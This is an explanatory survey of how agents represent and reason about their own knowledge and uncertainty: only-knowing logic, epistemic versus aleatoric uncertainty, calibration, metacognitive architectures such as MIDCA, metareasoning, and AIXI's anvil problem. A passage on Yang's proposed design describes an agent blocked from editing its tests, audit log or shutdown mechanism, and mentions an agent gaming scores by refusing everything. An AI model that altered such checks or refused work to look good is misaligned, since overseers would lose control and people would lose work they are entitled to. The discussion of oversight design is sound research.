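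1. O(p ∨ q) holds, where p is "a parcel is in room 1" and q is "a parcel is in room 2".
2. The set therefore includes a world where q is true and p is false, so the robot does not know p.
3. It also includes a world where p is true and q is false, so the robot does not know q.

If the robot knew p ∨ q and possibly more, neither conclusion would follow, since it might know p ∨ q from having seen a parcel in room 1. Levesque's operator also connects with Moore's logic, because the belief set of an agent that only knows α satisfies Moore's equation with α as the premise.

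### The cost of concluding "I do not know"

An agent can establish that it knows p with one proof, which might use two of its beliefs and ignore a million others. But to establish that it doesn't know p, it must show that no combination of its beliefs proves p. For example, the argument about Bo's extension would fail if the robot also believed that the extension is an odd number, and the robot can only rule that out by checking everything it believes.

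One possible state of the world in which all the robot's beliefs are true and p is false is enough to show that p does not follow from them, but such a state can be hard to find. If the beliefs concern 30 doors, each locked or unlocked, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. Good search programs avoid trying most of them in practice, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. In first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects or some object, no program can confirm every case in which a sentence does not follow.

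Schubert accepts a more modest notion of knowledge to limit the computation required. His agent has a retrieval procedure, ASK, that does a limited amount of inference. The agent knows a sentence if ASK returns "yes" and does not know it if ASK returns "no". If asked whether 76,543 is prime, the agent can correctly answer that it doesn't immediately know, then learn the answer by calculating. Unlike an ideal logician, this agent does not believe every consequence of its beliefs. But its "I do not know" might mean either that it has no relevant information or only that it has not thought for long enough. Uncertainty about the result of one's own computation therefore needs separate treatment.

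### Two coins with the same forecast

Logic divides questions into those the agent can settle and those it can't. Most of a robot's ignorance is a matter of degree, which it can represent with probabilities. Suppose an agent has tossed one coin 10 times and seen 5 heads, and another 1,000 times and seen 500. It forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss of either coin.

An agent predicting coin tosses is uncertain about the next toss for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is due to chance in the process itself, so more data would not reduce it. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair can't say how it will land. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance of the coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, and more tosses reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on what the agent can observe. If it had a camera fast enough to measure the coin's spin, some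 of the uncertainty it had treated as aleatoric would become epistemic.

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, which makes every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its estimate of the bias has a mean m = (h + 1)/(n + 2) and a standard deviation of

√(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the coin's bias is √(0.25/13), about 0.14. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a second coin, it is √(0.25/1,003), about 0.016. If the agent scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of its forecast of the next toss is 0.25 for both coins, but the part that comes from not knowing the bias is 0.019 for the first coin and 0.00025 for the second.

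These differences affect what the agent should do. Suppose it must choose heads or tails and keep that choice for the next 100 tosses, earning a point each time it is right. Without more information, it expects 50 points with either coin. A laboratory then offers to measure the coin's exact bias in exchange for 5 points. If the agent knew the bias, it would choose the more likely side. For the coin already tossed 10 times, this would raise the expected score by about 11.3 points, so the agent should accept. For the coin already tossed 1,000 times, it would add about 1.3 points, so the agent should decline.

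An agent that stores only the forecast has 0.5 for both coins, so any rule based on that number must give the same decision for both. It also cannot work out how much to learn from another toss. One more head should move the first forecast to 0.538 and the second only to 0.5005. To get either decision right, the agent must also store the number of tosses, or some other measure of how much evidence the forecast is based on.

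### Planning to learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent that stores its uncertainty can plan to reduce it. Researchers call the formal version a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*. The agent treats its belief about the environment as part of the current state, alongside its position. It can predict where an action will move it, what reward the action will earn, and how the resulting evidence will change its belief.

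Suppose the delivery robot has a familiar route that succeeds 60% of the time and a shortcut it has never tried. With a uniform prior, it gives the shortcut a 0.5 chance of success. A success would raise that estimate to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/3. Each successful trip earns 1 point. With two trips left, the familiar route is worth 1.2 points. Trying the shortcut first is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.13 points,

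because the robot would use the shortcut again after a success and go back to the familiar route after a failure. So it should not experiment. With five trips left, the familiar route is worth 3 points. The robot could try the shortcut once, then stay with it after a success or abandon it after a failure, which is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × (4 × 0.667) + 0.5 × (4 × 0.6) = 3.03 points.

The experiment is now worthwhile, and slightly more so if the robot would also abandon the shortcut after a later failure. The robot doesn't need a separate bonus for curiosity, because its planning already accounts for the value of information. A robot that always asks for help on the ramp could use the same calculation to decide when to risk a few attempts alone.

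The number of possible beliefs grows quickly. With ten unknown routes and 20 trips, there are about 69 billion possible records of successes and failures by route, and the robot would have to plan for all of them. Practical agents therefore approximate. In one common method, *posterior sampling*, the agent draws a random guess about the environment from its beliefs, acts as if the guess were true for a while, and then updates its beliefs. An uncertain agent draws varied guesses, so it tries varied actions.

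A neural network has no record of successes and failures to serve as the toss count. One substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. If five networks all give a trip a 0.5 chance of success, their agreement suggests that the outcome is largely a matter of chance. If they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the robot lacks data about trips like this one.

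Ensembles can agree for bad reasons. An agent that has not yet found any reward may train all its networks to predict zero everywhere, including in rooms it has never entered. In 2018 Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed *randomized prior functions* as a remedy. Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one:

prediction = trained network + β × fixed random network,

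where β sets the strength of the random part. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, nothing forces the trained networks to cancel out the random ones, so the members go on disagreeing and the agent has a reason to explore there.

Later work has cast doubt on how well such methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In 2024 Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues compared a wide range of estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found none that gave separate measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in practice. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argued that the two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. They also showed that popular measures of epistemic uncertainty can be poor estimates of what they are meant to measure,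 though they can still help in choosing which data to collect. An agent may therefore explore well by using the disagreement within an ensemble, even if that disagreement is not a reliable measure of what the agent does not know.

### Learners that must be right or abstain

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh took a stricter approach in 2008 with their "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, it must either make a prediction or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees the outcome, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be within a chosen error ε of the truth. It must also answer "I don't know" fewer times than a bound fixed in advance. For efficient learning, that bound may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

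Suppose the delivery robot has a keycard that opens exactly one of ten doors. At each door, it either predicts whether the card will work or says "I don't know" and tries the card. It keeps a list of the remaining hypotheses about which door the card opens, and predicts only if they all agree. At the first door, nine hypotheses imply that the card will fail and one implies that it will work, so the robot abstains. Each test removes at least one hypothesis, so the robot abstains at most nine times. In general, with N hypotheses and no noise, this method abstains at most N − 1 times.

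A learner allowed one mistake could avoid all nine abstentions by predicting "the card will fail" at every door until it was wrong once. Noise increases the number of abstentions. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 185 tosses are enough to learn a coin's bias to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the learner outputs "I don't know" before each of them.

In return, the KWIK guarantee covers inputs in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, unlike the guarantee that Ren and colleagues offer for robots that ask for help. A KWIK learner must detect when its data do not determine the answer for an input. Li, Littman and Walsh designed the framework for reinforcement learning, where an agent's own decisions change which situations it meets. An agent can treat every action whose result it does not know as if it led to the highest possible reward. It then tries those actions when they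 are worth reaching, and the cap on "I don't know" answers limits how long it explores.

### Calibration and selective answering

A stated probability is useful to others only if they can rely on it. An agent has good *calibration* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so one can't check it on a single claim. A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell easy questions from hard ones.

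Suppose two agents each face the same 1,000 questions and would get 800 right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 90% confidence to 800 answers, of which 720 are right, and 40% to the other 200, of which 80 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Now suppose they can decline questions, and they score 1 point for a right answer, minus 3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The first agent therefore answers everything and scores 800 − 600 = 200. The second declines the 200 questions where its confidence is 40% and scores 720 − 240 = 480.

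This practice is called *selective answering*. Researchers usually report the share of questions answered and the error rate on those answers. The second agent cuts its error rate from 20% to 10% by declining a fifth of the questions. To do this, it needs confidence scores that are lower for the hard questions than for the easy ones. It also needs calibration to know when a score is too low to answer. If it reported 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%, the order would be the same, but it would answer everything and score 200.

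Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often badly overconfident, more so than older and smaller ones. They found that a simple method, *temperature scaling*, corrected much of this overconfidence. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. That number is chosen using examples kept out of training, so the correction may not work in unfamiliar conditions. The method does not change which answer the network chooses. Language models raise further questions about calibration because they can express confidence in words as well as through the probabilities they assign to each word.

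### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The delivery robot might be unsure whether a fire door is open, which is uncertainty about the world. It might be sure that the door is open but unsure whether it can get through with a wide parcel, which is uncertainty about its own ability. It can treat both in the same way as the coin, by assigning probabilities to the possible states of the door or to its own success rate and updating them with new evidence. But someone may have replaced the door with a turnstile. If the robot's model allows only "open" and "shut", the turnstile is not among its hypotheses and gets no probability.

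Ordinary Bayesian updating can't repair this. After observing data D, the agent gives each hypothesis h the probability

P(h | D) = P(D | h)P(h) / Σ P(D | h′)P(h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the set. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the data are. A hypothesis outside the set has no share to begin with and can never gain one. The formula measures how well each hypothesis does compared with its rivals, so a set of bad hypotheses still produces a winner.

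Suppose an agent believes that a machine prints heads or tails at random, with a fixed chance of heads that is either 0.3 or 0.6. In fact the machine alternates between heads and tails. After 1,000 results, 500 of them heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.3 are about 10²⁹ to 1. The agent has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, but it is wrong, and more data would only make it more confident. If the chance of heads really were 0.6, a count of 500 or fewer would turn up less than once in a billion such runs. The odds don't reveal this problem because they measure only how well 0.6 fits the data relative to 0.3.

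The agent can look for the problem by checking whether its best hypothesis would plausibly have produced the data. A robot does this when it stops because events differ too much from its model's predictions. The check can suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better hypothesis, and it finds only the failures it tests for. If the agent's hypotheses had included a 0.5 chance of heads, the number of heads would have fit that hypothesis perfectly, and only a test of the order would have revealed the alternation. Adding "something else" as a hypothesis doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent must then specify how probable the data would be under it. In some theories of universal agents, the predicted probabilities may add up to less than 1, and one can interpret the missing probability as ignorance of this kind.

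McCarthy makes a similar point in *From Here to Human-Level AI*. Probabilities can handle uncertainty when someone has already fixed the set of possibilities, but in everyday life nobody has. His example is an exam question that asks how to find a building's height with a barometer. The examiner expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but they could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, measure shadows, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. McCarthy concludes that one can't limit in advance what knowledge might be relevant.

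### Sets of probabilities

*Imprecise probability* relaxes the requirement that an agent assign one exact probability to every event. The agent instead uses a set of probability distributions without choosing one as correct. The lowest and highest probabilities these distributions give an event form an interval, and a wide interval represents a lack of evidence.

The statistician Peter Walley developed a version that works for the two coins. A uniform prior leads to Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed tosses. Walley's model can also add two imaginary tosses, but it allows any split between heads and tails. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss lies between 5/12 and 7/12, or 0.417 and 0.583. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it lies between 0.499 and 0.501. Before any tosses, the interval runs from 0 to 1, whereas the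 uniform prior gives 0.5.

Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket worth 1 point if the next toss is heads, for 0.45 points. A cautious agent buys only if it expects a gain under every distribution in its set. It buys the ticket for the coin with 1,000 tosses and declines the one for the coin with 10. It would also refuse to sell a ticket on the 10-toss coin for 0.45, since the chance of heads might be as high as 0.583. An agent with the single forecast 0.5 would buy both tickets.

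This caution has drawbacks. The agent may pass up many good bets, and researchers disagree about which rule it should use when different distributions favour different actions. New information can also widen an interval, an effect known as *dilation*. Suppose an agent tosses a coin it knows to be fair and, separately, a coin about which it knows nothing, then learns only that both landed the same way up. If the unknown coin has a chance q of heads, the chance that the fair coin landed heads is now also q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning a true fact has widened the agent's estimate from exactly 0.5 to the whole range. A cautious enough agent might even pay to avoid learning that the coins matched.

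Intervals alone don't solve the problem of missing hypotheses. After 1,000 results from the alternating machine, Walley's interval is again 0.499 to 0.501, because every distribution in the set treats the order of the results as irrelevant. But a set of distributions can also express an incomplete claim, such as "in the long run, at least 40% of results are heads, in whatever order". That claim is true of the alternating machine, though no fixed chance of heads describes how the machine works. An agent that relies on the claim can buy a ticket on every result at 0.35 and be sure of gaining at least 0.05 points per ticket in the long run. Its actual gain would be 0.15 per ticket. An agent that had noticed the alternation would buy only when heads was due and gain 0.65 on every ticket.

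## The parts an agent needs to monitor and control itself

A delivery robot can store a good estimate of its chance of getting up a ramp, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it, and still attempt the ramp without using either. The estimate affects what the robot does only if some part of the robot reads it and can change the plan. To make a self-model useful in this way, designers have to add several parts to the basic loop of perceiving, deciding and acting.

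### Five additions to the loop

Each part prevents a different failure:

1. Access to internal states. The robot's planner and memory have to report how they are doing, for example that a search for a route found nothing. Without such reports, the robot observes only that it is still standing in the corridor, and can't tell a blocked route from a crashed planner.
2. A store for facts about itself. Without one, a robot that got stuck on the ramp on Monday has no reason to expect trouble on Tuesday.
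3. A monitor that compares expected with actual performance. Without one, the log fills up with four-minute trips that took nine minutes, and nothing marks them as a problem.
4. A controller that can stop, ask for help, replan or learn. Without one, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot carries on.
5. A way to revise the self-model after the agent changes. Without one, a robot with a new wheel or new software goes on planning with facts about the old machine.

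Without a controller, a robot with detailed logs and a good monitor could record its failures but not correct them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) treats a log or guardrail as only raw material until the agent can use the resulting diagnosis to select a different way of reasoning while it is running.

The parts can be very small, as in the robot that stores and corrects a single number for its drift. Metacognition applies the same parts to the agent's reasoning. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) call a system metacognitive if it uses self-models when it interacts with itself, and they exclude models of the body.

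### Monitoring and control

Much of the computational work on metacognition builds on a scheme from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognition into two or more levels. The object level does the ordinary work, such as searching memory for a word. The meta level contains a model of the object level. It monitors the object level by receiving information from it and controls it by sending it commands.

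Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue uses both monitoring and control. They notice that the search has stalled although the word feels close, which is monitoring. They then switch to another strategy, such as describing what the word means, which is control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* relates monitoring and control to feedback loops that test for a discrepancy, act to reduce it and test again. A thermostat also runs such a loop, but without a model of the boiler. The meta level has a model of the search, so it can predict that another minute of searching would probably fail and stop the search early.

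### One failure traced through MIDCA

Michael Cox and his collaborators built these two levels into a program called MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. At the object level, it perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, checks its goals, commits to a goal, plans and acts. After each phase, it runs a full second cycle that takes a record of the first as input.

Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, write the agent's self-model as

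Ω = (S, A, ω),

where S is the set of possible mental states, A the set of mental actions, such as planning or explaining, and ω a function that gives the mental state each action should produce. A mental state consists of seven variables, including the current goal, the current plan and any discrepancies the agent has noticed. The function ω supplies expectations about reasoning. If the agent has a goal and runs its planner, for example, there should be a plan in memory afterwards.

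Their example is a gardening agent that must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. Its model of herbicide is wrong, because it treats spraying as affecting only the target square:

1. The agent sprays an invasive plant, and the native plant in the next square dies.
2. The object level notices that a plant it should have preserved is gone. It looks for an explanation and finds none. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the agent would have blamed the gardener, and its metacognitive cycle would have had nothing to correct.
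3. The meta level compares the record with the self-model. Running the explanation process on a discrepancy should have produced an explanation, and it did not.
4. The meta level searches a library of stored patterns for failures of reasoning. One pattern fits: the agent sprayed, no other agent was near, and so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. The agent adopts the goal of learning a better model of spraying.
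5. A planner turns this goal into a plan with one step, which is to run a learning program. If the dead plant stood directly north of the target, the program infers that spraying a square also sprays the square to its north.
6. The agent adds this effect to its description of spraying and returns to gardening. Later accidents can fill in the other directions.

The team tested the agent on 2,000 random problems per experiment, using a 10 × 10 grid with 1 to 20 goals and 100 problems for each number of goals. The agent achieved a larger share of its goals than a standard planning agent that sprayed every invasive plant regardless of what grew next to it. The gap was wider when 75% of the plants were native than when 60% were, because fewer native plants were then next to invasive ones.

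The standard agent could neither learn nor reject harmful goals, so the comparison shows that learning helps, but not that the second cycle does. An agent that simply updated its model of spraying after every surprise might have done as well. Cox and his collaborators regard a comparison with such an agent as problematic, because they count deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognition. The most important step, from an unexplained death to incomplete knowledge of spraying, also came from a stored pattern that closely fitted the case.

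Besides learning, MIDCA's controller can switch to a different planning method or change the agent's goals. It can also act before a failure: if the agent has had to suspend a goal, the controller can hand that goal to another agent willing to take it on.

### Where other architectures keep self-knowledge

MIDCA is a *cognitive architecture*, a general design for a mind that fixes the memories and processes all its programs share. Cox and colleagues compare several of these designs, as do Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. The designs differ mainly in whether self-knowledge has a place of its own:

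| Architecture | Where information about its own reasoning sits | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| CLARION | A separate metacognitive component | Adjusts learning rates and thresholds, and the balance between symbolic and sub-symbolic processing |
| Soar | Working memory, plus a separate memory of past episodes | Opens a "substate" when it cannot choose an action, and reasons there about the impasse |
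| ACT-R | Working memory, plus one long-term memory for facts and events | Reflects on stored descriptions of its procedures and changes them |
| LIDA | No separate component | Runs sequences of internal actions that change strategy or drop one that has gone on too long |

The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to state what cognitive architectures have in common. In the model, working memory holds the current situation and goals, and stored procedures select one action at a time. Laird and colleagues propose that metacognition is this same process operating on working memory contents that are about the agent itself, so it needs no second cycle. They would add three things to the model: status reports from each module to working memory, such as a failed retrieval or low confidence in a result; an episodic memory that lets the agent replay its earlier reasoning; and the ability to hold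 imagined situations in working memory, marked so that the agent doesn't confuse them with the real one.

One example is an agent playing Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. The agent retrieves "tripe" from memory, along with the information that the word is uncommon. It tries to recall an episode involving the word and fails, but its memory's status report shows that the word is very familiar. An uncommon word that seems familiar was probably an answer in an earlier game, so the agent discards it. In another example, a robot puts leftovers in the fridge one by one, closing the door each time. After its instructor tells it to improve, it replays the episode, notices that it keeps closing a door it is about to open, and learns to leave the door open until the last item is in.

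The unified design lets an agent use all its knowledge and abilities, including asking other people, when it reasons about itself. However, the agent can't inspect its long-term memory directly. MIDCA can look up its description of spraying and edit it, whereas the kind of agent Laird and his co-authors describe would have to infer what was wrong from its remembered behaviour. Some of the same researchers had earlier suggested a dedicated part. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) adds a module for metacognitive assessment and links it to one for emotion.

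There is no evidence that either design performs better. The 2025 proposal contains worked examples but no experiments. Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning and found no shared benchmarks for comparing them. They also found that researchers tended to start again from human psychology rather than build on earlier systems.

### When to stop thinking

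Running an extra cycle after every phase takes time, and Cox and his collaborators concede that an agent in a hurry may do better to spend that time on the task. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule for such decisions around 1990 by treating each computation as an action with a cost. The agent should go on thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost of the delay:

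net value of computing = (expected value of the best choice afterwards) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost of delay).

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, use the term "expected value of computation" for the net change in value expected from further computation. It is negative when the delay loses more value than the computation gains, and when no result could change the choice. Liu (1999) lists both kinds of case in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of Russell and Wefald's work.

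Suppose the delivery robot has a plan for its round that is worth 5 points. Another order of visits would be worth either 8 points or 0, and based on past rounds the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. It can work out which from information it already has, but this takes a minute, and it loses a point for each minute of delay. Without calculating, it should keep its plan, since the alternative is worth 4 points on average. If it calculates, it will get 8 points half the time and keep its 5-point plan the other half, for an average of 6.5 before subtracting the delay. That is a gain of 1.5 points for a delay that loses 1, so it should calculate. If the calculation took two minutes, it should set off at once with its current plan. If the alternative could never be worth more than 4.5 points, it shouldn't calculate even for a second, because no result would change its plan.

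Suppose the best order the robot has found is worth 8 points. It could spend another minute looking for a better one, with a 20% chance of finding one worth 10. The expected gain is now only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so the robot should stop thinking and go.

A robot that looks only one step ahead can stop calculating too early. Suppose the calculation has two 30-second stages and gives no usable result after the first. The first stage alone loses half a point and gains nothing, so the robot never starts, even though completing both stages would be worthwhile. Considering every possible sequence of computations would avoid this mistake but could take longer than solving the original problem.

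The rule also depends on how long the robot's own planner takes and how often it finds something better. These facts belong in a self-model, and they can become outdated. If an engineer installs a planner that is twice as fast, a robot that still uses the old figures will give up on calculations that have become worthwhile.

### Neural networks that model themselves

In the systems described so far, people decided what the self-model would contain. Other researchers have asked what happens when a neural network has a model of its own processing. One line of work comes from *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015), which describes attention as the competition between signals for the brain's limited computing resources. According to the theory, the brain controls attention better when it has a simplified model of it.

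In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano tested this idea on an artificial agent that had to catch a moving object but could see clearly only inside a "spotlight" that it moved around. When the agent also received a simple map of where its spotlight was, it learned to track and catch the object. When the researchers switched the map off after training, the agent's performance fell sharply. Agents that never had the map learned poorly, even though their other inputs contained enough information, in principle, to solve the task.

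The researchers supplied the map, however, so the experiment does not show that a network would build one. The map also resembles a battery reading more than a full self-model, since it showed where the spotlight was but the agent still had to learn where each action would move it. Much of the benefit might come from having useful information in a convenient form. Added components might also help just because they make the network larger, and *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) includes an experiment designed to check for that.

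Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to predict their own internal activity while they did another job. Training lowers an error score, which here had two parts:

total error = w₁ × (classification error) + w₂ × (average squared error in predicting the network's own activations).

Both the predictions and the activations depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second part either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The team expected the latter to make the networks simpler.

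They tested networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, with ten runs of each version. For digits, they used hidden layers of 64 to 512 neurons and set w₂ between 1 and 50. They measured simplicity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Networks that predicted themselves were simpler on both measures in all three tasks. Their accuracy rose slightly on film reviews but did not improve on digits or photographs. With w₂ at 20 or 50, digit networks of the two smallest sizes failed to learn the task properly.

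The result is only limited evidence about self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the final layer had to predict the hidden layer directly beneath it, which is also its input, so it could do this perfectly by copying. The networks did not use the predictions for anything. The team removed those outputs before measuring simplicity, and the classifiers worked without them. The team compared these networks only with ones that had no extra task, so predicting some other set of numbers might have simplified them too. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way should also be easier for other agents to predict, which would help in cooperation, but these experiments involved no other agents.

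### A self-model built from records

An agent built on a language model can easily write a convincing but false description of itself. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a design in which the language model may read and summarise the agent's self-model but may not write its most important entries. Separate services write those entries, taking the agent's identity from a signed file, its list of tools from a registry, its history from logs that reveal tampering, and its estimates of its own competence from hidden tests and verified results.

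The competence estimates start from the same counts of successes and failures as Laplace's rule. Suppose a coding agent has fixed 45 of 50 bugs, which gives an estimate of 46/52, or 0.88. If its owner then replaces the underlying language model, the old record should lose weight or the agent should face new tests under Yang's design. Yang doesn't specify how much weight the record should lose. If each old result counted for a tenth as much, the estimate would be 5.5/7, or 0.79. One new failure would then lower it to 0.69, compared with 0.87 if the old record kept its full weight.

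Before acting, the agent consults its self-model and chooses whether to work alone, use a tool, ask, delegate or decline. A separately administered system checks each action against the agent's permissions. The agent can request more authority but can't grant it to itself, and it can't edit its tests, its audit log or the mechanism that shuts it down. If the agent is wrong about its permissions, the outside check should still block unauthorized actions.

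Yang describes the paper as a proposal and reports no implementation. One of the nine hypotheses Yang leaves for others to test is that an agent with a self-model built from records would be better calibrated and recover from errors better than an agent that infers its abilities from the current conversation. The suggested tests include swapping the agent's tools without warning and instructing it to invent a history for itself. They also track how many tasks the agent takes on, so that it can't score well by refusing everything. Some weaknesses are already apparent in the design. If a hidden test is faulty, its result still enters the self-model as authoritative, and the language model may misread or ignore a correct entry.

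### Monitoring the monitor

If an agent needs a monitor because its reasoning can fail, the monitor would seem to need one too, and so on without end. This problem is practical as well as philosophical. If MIDCA's library contained no pattern for the gardening accident, its meta level could not explain the failure, and there is no third level to detect this.

The regress of monitors follows only if a monitor has to catch every failure. Nelson and Narens require at least two levels, so designers can stop at two. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of a robot's 100 failures a year. A second monitor that catches half of what the first one misses adds 10, and a third that catches half of the remainder adds 5. If building and running a monitor costs as much as 8 failures, the robot should have two. Some designs can also add levels only when needed. In the scheme of Laird and colleagues, an agent can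 use the same machinery to reason about its earlier reasoning about itself, and can return to its task at any time.

The arithmetic holds only if the monitors fail for different reasons. If they all rely on the same faulty wheel counter, the second may miss every error that the first one missed. A check from a different source can then be more useful than another monitor. The instructor's complaint provided such a check for the robot at the fridge, which had finished its task without noticing anything wrong.

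## Agents that are part of the world they model

The delivery robot can keep a record of its wheel drift, its success rate on the ramp and the speed of its planner. The program that reads this record runs on a computer inside the robot, and a fall or an engineer could change or destroy that computer. An agent is *embedded* if its machinery is part of the environment it acts on, so that the environment can change that machinery. Every physical agent is embedded, but AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent, is not. Researchers have used AIXI to study what goes wrong when an agent leaves itself out of its model of the world, and how much of itself an agent can include.

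### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output its *percepts*, each of which consists of an observation and a reward.

AIXI starts with all such programs and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output does not match its percepts so far. The remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, determine ξ(e | h, a), the probability AIXI gives to the percept e if it takes the action a after the history h. The value of a history is

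V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(hae)],

where r(e) is the reward in e, and hae is the history with the new action and percept added. AIXI stops counting rewards at a fixed horizon, so V is zero from there on. At each step, it takes the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history, one of 100 bits and one of 103. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. AIXI can press one of two buttons, once. Both programs predict 1 point for the left button. For the right button, the shorter program predicts 0 points and the longer one predicts 10. The right button therefore has an expected value of 10/9, about 1.11 points, so AIXI presses it. If the longer program had one more bit, the right button's expected value would be only 10/17, about 0.59 points, and AIXI would press the left one.

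Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate its probabilities exactly. Some programs compute forever without producing output, and no general method can identify them all. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps to respond.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can rewrite the player. AIXI resembles this player partly because of the maximum inside V(hae), which means that AIXI values every future as if it will go on choosing the best action at each later step. As the Alignment Forum's page *Anvil Problem* notes, this holds even for futures in which something has predictably destroyed the machine that does the choosing.

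The other reason is that AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but it needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps to choose an action, far more than the t steps each of its hypotheses can use. A hypothesis can still include the computer that runs an approximation of AIXI, as a box with wires in it. But AIXI's actions enter every hypothesis as input from outside, so no hypothesis can explain them as the output of that computer.

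### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defends the claim in a dialogue with a fictional supporter of AIXI. The argument has five steps:

1. AIXI cannot represent that its choices come from a computer in the world.
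2. It therefore values every plan as if it could still choose well afterwards, including plans that crush the computer.
3. AIXI's percepts have never stopped before. Among the programs that fit its past, the shortest will usually go on producing percepts, because a rule for stopping takes extra bits.
4. Dropping an anvil on the computer may then look harmless or even useful. If the camera lens is dirty, for example, AIXI might expect to see more clearly once it has smashed the camera.
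5. If AIXI expects more reward from dropping the anvil than from anything else it could do, it drops the anvil and destroys the computer.

These premises show that AIXI may destroy its computer, but they don't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that it will. AIXI presses an unfamiliar button only if the expected reward is high enough, rather than trying every action to see what happens.

The third step is the most disputed. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output, and one can read their share of the probability as an implicit estimate of death. In a comment on Bensinger's article, Cole Wyeth says that such a program could be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. Bensinger thinks these cases will be rare. A program that has output 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 might naturally run down to an endless series of zeros, but a robot's past is irregular and every bad spell in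 it has ended, so nothing in it points to a permanent stop. He also rejects adding a special "death" symbol to the programs' output, because if AIXI has never seen the symbol, a program that will output it tomorrow is longer, and so less probable, than one that carries on as before.

Bensinger distinguishes AIXI's mistake from a newborn's. A newborn might drop something heavy on itself because it has never seen anyone get hurt, but it would learn from experience. AIXI could watch an anvil crush an identical machine and still not learn that its own percepts can end, because it would go on receiving them. A person who sees someone else die can reason that they are both the same kind of thing, but AIXI's hypotheses contain no agent of its own kind to compare itself with.

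### Whether AIXI could learn caution

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. People have believed in immaterial souls for most of history and still avoided falling rocks. According to Wyeth's summary of Hutter's view in the comments on Bensinger's article, AIXI would build a self-model by watching itself act, as a person can watch their own hand writing. It would learn how its hardware works, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

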